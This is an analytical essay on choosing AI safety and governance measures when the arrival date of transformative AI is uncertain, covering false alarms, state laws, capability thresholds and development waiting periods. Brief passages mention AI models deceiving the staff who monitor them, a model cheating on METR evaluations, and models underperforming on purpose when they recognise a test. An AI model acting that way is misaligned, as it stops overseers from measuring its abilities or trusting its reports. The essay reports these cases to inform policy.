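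Counties differ in many ways besides their false alarms, so experiments are more informative about cause and effect. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, gave people in Britain points to spend on protection against extreme seasons. Over nine rounds, some received accurate forecasts, some received many false alarms, and others received many forecasts that missed an extreme season. People who had received many false alarms spent less when the next warning came. Those who had experienced many missed alarms spent more, whether or not there was a warning. But both effects were small compared with the effect of the forecast's stated probability of an extreme season, and people still spent more when that probability was higher.

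This suggests that one false alarm about AI would do limited damage, especially if the people who gave the warning had stated a probability. Repeated false alarms are more dangerous. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, Washington, a town below a large dam. When the dam's siren went off by mistake in July 2020, residents jammed the roads trying to escape. Seven more false alarms followed within four years. Each time, the mayor drove up to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming.

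Carnation may be a better comparison for AI than the tornado surveys. Lim told Nautilus that people used to tornado warnings might respond quite differently to a warning of an unprecedented dam failure. Just as nobody has seen transformative AI arrive, nobody in Carnation had seen the dam fail, so residents had no real disaster to remind them why the siren existed.

Lost credibility counts as part of d in the break-even test. If a false alarm made the public's response to a later, correct warning 10% less effective, and a full response would have prevented a loss of 50, the harm would be 5. That alone would raise the threshold in the first example from 2% to 11%. A private programme to train safety researchers would avoid most of this harm, unlike a televised warning that named a year.

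### Racing and emergency powers

A government that believes a rival is about to get a decisive technology may try to get it first. In the late 1950s, US intelligence estimates suggested that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful, but the United States had already committed to a large missile build-up. AI has prompted similar proposals. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. If AGI then took another twenty years, each country could point to the other's programme as a reason to continue its own.

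Fear of AI can also lead governments to take sweeping powers at home. Kapoor and Narayanan argue against this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts much of their case that AI will change the economy slowly but thinks its unpredictable dangers may justify stopping companies from selling some products.

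Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary the more of these features it has: it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, it falls on companies that did not cause those harms, and it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. They don't rule out such measures, but they want stronger justification for each feature.

They doubt that restricting access to powerful AI would achieve much. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, a permanent inspection agency and even military force. It was feasible partly because a bomb needs hard-to-obtain enriched uranium, and AI has no comparable bottleneck. The essay estimates that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To gain more time than that, a government would have to license models, restrict downloads and perhaps control what researchers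 publish, and then do something similar for the next powerful technology.

Some past security measures were reversed, while others proved harder to undo. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The expansion of FBI surveillance that followed a wave of dynamite attacks lasted longer. An official who expects to give up emergency powers if AI comes late can't be sure her successors will do the same.

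They acknowledge that their argument is weaker against modest measures. They put testing models before release low on their scale because it could give defenders time to prepare, and they accept that restricting access to advanced systems may help for a short time. A delay of a few months can help a great deal, but only if people use the time, for example to fix hospitals' software.

The essay also deals mainly with people who misuse AI. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier work, the AI Futures Project argued that strengthening defences does not help against misaligned systems, since the AI that defenders rely on could be misaligned too. It also said it does not want to ban open models while leaving companies alone, because it expects the companies' own systems to become dangerous first. The writer Stephen Downes (2026) also disagreed with the May essay, but gave few reasons.

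Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in society's ability to withstand attacks, and they admit that the US government has done little of this. They warn that if this continues, policymakers will be forced into the extraordinary measures their essay opposes. Doing too little now could therefore produce the same overreaction as acting too early. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes a similar conflict between people who find the spread of powerful AI intolerable and people who find the likely government response almost as bad.

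In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that drastic interventions would make things "much worse" if AI turned out to be a normal technology. In the break-even test, that means a large d. If d is as large as L, a drastic intervention is worthwhile only if early arrival is more likely than not. But their argument gives no reason to reject a cheap programme that does no harm if AI comes late.

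### When waiting is worth its price

Better evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. Suppose the official puts the chance of early arrival at 20%, and her programme has the same figures as before (L = 50, c = 1 and d = 5). Acting now gains her 5 on average. She could instead wait a year for evidence that is right 80% of the time. If it indicated late arrival, her estimate would fall to about 6%, below the 11% threshold, and she would cancel the programme. Waiting is better if a programme started a year later would still be ready in time in more than about three-quarters of the cases in which AI arrives early.

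If the programme does no harm when AI comes late, the threshold is only 2%. Even reassuring evidence would leave her estimate at 6%, so she would go ahead anyway and gain nothing by waiting a year.

The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the same trade-off in climate policy. Waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. Early action is worth more when they learn slowly and a tipping point may be close. With AI, evidence and danger may both come quickly. New measurements appear every few months, but the rapid progress they show leaves less time to act on them.

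The start of the COVID-19 pandemic shows the risk of waiting. The AI Futures Project recounts that on 3 March 2020, Cowen described a dispute between people who extrapolated the growth in cases and people who thought that very bad outcomes were rare and wanted more evidence. He leaned towards the first group. By the time the second group was convinced, the virus had spread around the world. The AI Futures Project grants that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, so the pandemic doesn't show that early action is usually right.

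An official can sometimes spend a little to learn more before making a larger decision. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can adopt AI now, wait, or run a small trial first. If the company waits, it keeps its options open but learns nothing about using AI in its own business. It would learn something from a trial, but the trial is worth paying for only if it leaves the company better able to adopt AI later. A government could similarly train a few people to test advanced models before it decides whether to license those models. *Radical Optionality* recommends this kind of policy, in which governments build the expertise they would need to regulate transformative AI without yet committing to particular rules.

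This works only if the official is free to stop. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning that a trial preserves a choice only if its possible losses are limited and someone will make a genuine decision at the end. If an agency will extend a pilot scheme whatever the results, it has committed itself by starting the pilot. The economist Charles Sims makes a related point about environmental policy. Sunk costs and political inflexibility are reasons to adopt weaker protections than would otherwise be best, while irreversible damage to the environment is a reason to adopt stronger ones. He notes that the first effect is often larger.

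Lawmakers can reduce the harm from a mistaken rule by giving it an end date. Suppose the harm, d, of 5 would build up evenly over ten years, and the rule expires after two unless they vote to renew it. If they let it lapse once AI looks likely to come late, d falls to 1, and the threshold for adopting the rule drops from 11% to 4%. An end date helps much less when the harm continues after the policy stops, as when a chip embargo has already created a rival industry.

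## Safety and governance measures that suit any arrival date

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change society over decades, while the AI Futures Project thinks superintelligence could be only a few years away. Yet both want AI companies to disclose more about their systems and let outsiders check them. A government that doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive can start with standing measures like these, which are worth having whatever the date. It can also adopt triggered measures, which take effect once AI shows a particular ability, whenever that happens. Delaying measures slow development to give people longer to prepare.

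### What state laws already require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations, over 300 times as many as GPT-3 took. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, what they will do if they find one, and how they protect their models from theft. The law leaves most of the framework's content to the company, but a company that doesn't follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million.

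Companies also have to report critical safety incidents. If a model deceives the staff who monitor it, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, the company has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert the authorities. From 2027, the office will send the governor and legislature an annual, anonymised summary of these reports.

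Outsiders rarely see the models a company uses in-house, so some dangers will become known only if an employee reports them. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing employees who work on these risks if they warn the authorities about a serious danger. The largest companies must also give their staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

Two other states have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, and the state has already opened registration for them, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor can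 check whether a company ran the tests it described, which readers of a published framework cannot do.

These laws don't depend on a forecast because they mainly produce information. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, an incident report may be one of the few warnings officials get. If it arrives in 2046, officials will have two decades of incident reports to learn from.

SB 53's reporting duty has large gaps. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal a company's best model, and the company would owe California no report until someone was hurt. For early warning, officials also need reports of near misses, which aviation regulators receive.

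### Making society harder to damage

Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer to AI risk is resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they divide resilience policies into four groups. One protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. Another builds the capacity to respond, for instance by hiring technical experts into government and funding research on AI risks. A third provides specific protections, including early warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers. They describe all of these as "no regret" policies because the policies would help however AI develops.

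When worms first spread through the internet and caused billions of dollars in damage, governments left access to computers open while companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at distributing fixes. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan urge governments to extend that kind of protection to schools, hospitals and power grids, which often can't afford it. To guard against biological attacks, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. Screening would also stop an attacker who had never used AI, so it would be worth paying for even if transformative AI never arrived.

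The fourth group of policies in the 2025 essay includes encouraging companies to release models that anyone can download and spreading authority among several competing regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these policies might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so changing course would only stop further releases. A government that takes early arrival seriously has good reason to adopt the first three groups and hold back on the fourth.

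### What Congress has proposed

As of 4 December 2026, the United States had no federal law of this kind. The newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some harms and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

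Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it this month, they would begin in mid-2028, only half a year before an arrival at the end of that year.

Politicians also disagree about whether a federal law should override state ones. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues for a single national law because different rules are costly and confusing. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees.

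This dispute matters more if transformative AI arrives soon. A three-year suspension of state laws would do little harm if transformative AI is twenty years away, because states could act afterwards, but if it is two years away, the suspension would cover the whole period in which those laws could help. Someone unsure of the date should therefore want strong federal protections in place before agreeing to suspend state laws.

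### Thresholds instead of dates

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, rather than trying to predict the date of the next crash. Regulators introduced new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010. AI developers have adopted a similar idea in if-then commitments. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example: if an AI model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users can't easily get it to do so.

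To make such a commitment, a developer first names the dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. It chooses tests that should reveal the ability before it releases the model, and describes the safeguards it will need if the model has that ability. It also says what it will do if the safeguards aren't ready, such as delaying the release. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published frameworks of this kind.

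Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows one threshold in use. The company had promised stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one test described in the model's system card, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only ordinary internet resources averaged 25%, and those who could also use Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%.

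That result left open whether the model had crossed the threshold, a possibility Anthropic had ruled out for every earlier model. Anthropic therefore turned on the stronger protections as a precaution, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Automatic filters began to monitor conversations and block dangerous help with weapons. To make the model's weights harder to steal, Anthropic required two people to approve certain kinds of access to them and limited how fast data could leave its systems.

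Nobody had to forecast that this would happen in May 2025, but the company did have to decide in advance what results would be worrying and have the filters ready. It had published the method behind the filters a few months earlier. If it had started work only after the test, it would have had to choose between a long delay and an unprotected release.

The time available for a response depends on how early the trigger is set and how fast AI is improving. Suppose officials expect danger when AI can complete tasks that take a person a month, and they set the trigger at tasks that take a week. The length of task AI can complete would have to double twice between those points. That would take about seven months at METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, or about 13 months at the average rate since 2019. A response that takes a year to build would be ready in time only at the slower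 rate, so officials should start building it now or set the trigger earlier.

A company can also rewrite a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient. In February 2026 *Time* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework but requires it to publish and justify any important change within 30 days. Amodei now wants the law to go further, with thresholds that block companies from training or deploying a model whose abilities have outgrown its safeguards. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal on the same day, under which AI companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next threshold.

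### Ways to buy time

In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,171 signatories, AI company employees warned that society might need "the option to buy time" and asked for help developing the tools to do it, which nobody yet had. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter. So did John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, who wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

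Developing a tool is a much smaller commitment than using it. Researchers could work out how to verify how much computing a rival devotes to AI research, and the work would keep much of its value even if nobody needed to slow down until the 2040s. But the letter left open what a slowdown would consist of. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work. He expects governments to try it soon anyway, and warns that if nobody develops workable versions now, policymakers will adopt a flawed one.

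On 30 November, Amodei proposed a limit on how quickly AI can improve its successors (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could later extend the wait. Amodei opposes stopping AI development because he thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and that careful companies can build it safely.

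Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. During those two weeks, its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay freed staff for security work, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in the company's internal systems. It also notes that Anthropic's wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone, a sign of how hard it is for one company to slow down while its competitors continue.

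Researchers can keep using the previous model during a 60-day wait, so the wait delays their work by less than 60 days. Suppose they work at twice their old pace with the new model and 1.8 times with the previous one (invented figures). During the wait they do 108 days' work at the old pace instead of 120. With the new model, they need six days to make up the missing 12. If the new model would instead have raised their pace from five times the old pace to ten, the same wait would put them 30 days behind. The rule therefore delays research most when AI is speeding it up most. If progress stalls and each model is only slightly better than the last, the rule barely delays research.

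The delay builds up over successive models, because each one arrives later and then has to wait too. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Amodei had argued in his first essay on pacing that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If the relationship stays roughly the same for longer waits, gaining a year would require a wait of about six months.

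Lifland (2026) gets similar results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates depend on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues.

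Lifland still supports the wait but wants a longer one, since he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. This leads to his main disagreement with Amodei, over China. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies rarely lead China by more than six to twelve months. They could give up four months and probably stay ahead, but not several years. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if China seems determined to race.

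These estimates come from a model whose makers expect transformative AI soon, and Lifland describes his own as highly uncertain. But the reason the delays are short doesn't depend on their dates. Any rule that lets a company keep using its previous AI model will slow it only by however much faster it would work with the new one.

David Sacks, the White House adviser who called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", objects that large companies can afford the fixed cost of compliance but small ones cannot, especially if they make many customised models. This is a reasonable objection to auditing every AI company, but a weaker one to rules that cover only companies at or near the frontier, as Amodei's would. VandeHei and Allen add that small models can be dangerous too, particularly if users can download and change them. That is a reason to limit some models, and it makes an exemption for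 small companies harder to defend.

For now, delay depends on what companies choose to do. They signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but there was still no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### The measures at three dates

The next table compares the measures if transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, 2036 or 2056.

| Measure | Arrival in 2 years | Arrival in 10 years | Arrival in 30 years | Cost if AI is late |
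|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | In force in California, with little data yet | A decade of records to learn from | Helps if lawmakers update the definitions | Low |
| Published safety frameworks | In force in California | Help, and become easier to compare | Help if they cover new kinds of AI | Low |
| Annual audits in Illinois | One round at most | About nine rounds | Help if auditors keep up with the technology | Moderate, mostly fees and staff time |
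| Resilience | Quick fixes only, such as securing hospital software | Time for most of the programme | Helps, with regular maintenance | Low, because it also prevents ordinary attacks and accidents |
| Capability thresholds | Help only if the response is nearly ready | Time to improve tests and safeguards | Help if developers replace old tests | Low until a test triggers the response |
| International tools for pacing | Probably too late for a full system | Enough time if work starts soon | Ready, but may need rebuilding | Research money, and the risk of misuse |
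| 60 to 90 day wait | Needs a quick law or voluntary adoption; gains months | In time; still gains only months | The same | Small if new models add little to research |

Most of the measures work best if AI arrives in about ten years. If it arrived in two years, some of them would not have started yet, and if it arrived in thirty, governments would have had to revise nearly all of them. This is a reason to start the slow ones now, even for someone who thinks arrival in 2028 is unlikely, because starting late would do much more harm than starting early. The likely harm from starting too early, discussed in the previous section, is small for almost every measure.

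The row on tools for pacing is the exception. A government that can monitor and limit AI research could use that power to favour a company or hide its own programme. If AI arrives late, the government would hold that power for decades without the emergency that justified it. Congress could reduce this risk by funding research on these tools now and requiring a separate vote before anyone uses them.

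### Too weak for an early arrival

Measures that nearly everyone can accept tend to be mild. SB 53 doesn't let California stop a company from training or releasing a model. Its maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be subject to it. If AI arrives in two years and is as dangerous as Lifland fears, these laws might help people see a disaster more clearly but not prevent it.

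A policy can therefore pass a least-regret test and still be badly inadequate. To use invented figures again, suppose an early arrival would cause a loss of 100, and standing measures would prevent 5 of it at a cost of 0.1. The measures are worth having if the chance of early arrival is above 2%, but an early arrival would still cause a loss of 95. A funder or minister who settles for these measures because nobody objects to them has in effect planned only for late arrival.

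Measures already in place make stronger ones easier to adopt. A waiting period is hard to enforce unless somebody inside the company can see how its researchers use each model. Lifland supports Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators in every frontier company, although he thinks the rest of Amodei's plan is far too mild. Evaluators who start work in 2027 could check that companies observe a 14-day wait that year, and a much longer one later if the evidence justified it.

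Kapoor and Narayanan would object that a government already set up to enforce modest limits will find it easier to impose severe ones. They ask anyone who proposes restrictions to say where the restrictions would stop. Supporters can write that stopping point into the law, for example by allowing a longer wait only after outside evaluators find that AI has crossed a stated threshold.

### When tests miss the danger

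Any such threshold depends on a test that works. When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in 2023, the chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations. According to the 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, its developers had apparently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. That failure did little harm, but a test for a dangerous ability can also miss behavior that appears only in uses the developers didn't expect.

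Testers may also disagree about what a result means. METR handled GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in three ways and got very different time horizons. A law that applied to models with time horizons above 40 hours would have covered Sol under two of those methods but not the third, and the company would have had a strong reason to argue for the third. A model that recognises a test could also do badly on purpose, and researchers have already got models to do this in experiments.

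Lifland doubts that evaluators can reliably settle such questions with today's methods. He prefers to limit the amount of computing that companies devote to AI research, which inspectors could measure without judging how dangerous a model is. But this limit burdens companies from the day it starts, whether or not the models are dangerous. Someone who expects AI to arrive late will find such a limit much harder to accept than a threshold.

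Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 suggests that developers can also deal with weak tests by acting when they can no longer rule out a dangerous ability. This catches more dangerous models but causes more false alarms. Those false alarms are acceptable when the response is a filter that blocks a narrow set of requests about weapons. They would do much more harm if every uncertain result halted a company's research, so officials should demand stronger evidence for more disruptive responses. Spot checks, incident reports and whistleblowers can catch some of what the tests miss, provided that they don't have the same weaknesses.

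### Rules that age

A rule written for today's AI may work badly for the AI of 2036. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation can fix categories too early. For example, a law that labels insurance a "high-risk" use of AI treats a system that rejects claims the same as one that only reads scanned forms. New tasks will also appear that nobody has thought to classify.

SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations will also become outdated. OpenAI found that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result in image recognition about every 16 months. If that rate applied to frontier models and lasted ten years, a company could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using about 5 × 10²³, roughly one two-hundredth of the threshold. The law would still cover the biggest companies, because their largest models will almost certainly stay above the threshold. But it would not cover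 a smaller company whose model was as capable as the ones that worried lawmakers in 2025.

California has partly allowed for this. From 2027, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to change the definitions of the models and companies the law covers. Changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them, and it will have received at most two sets of recommendations if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2028.
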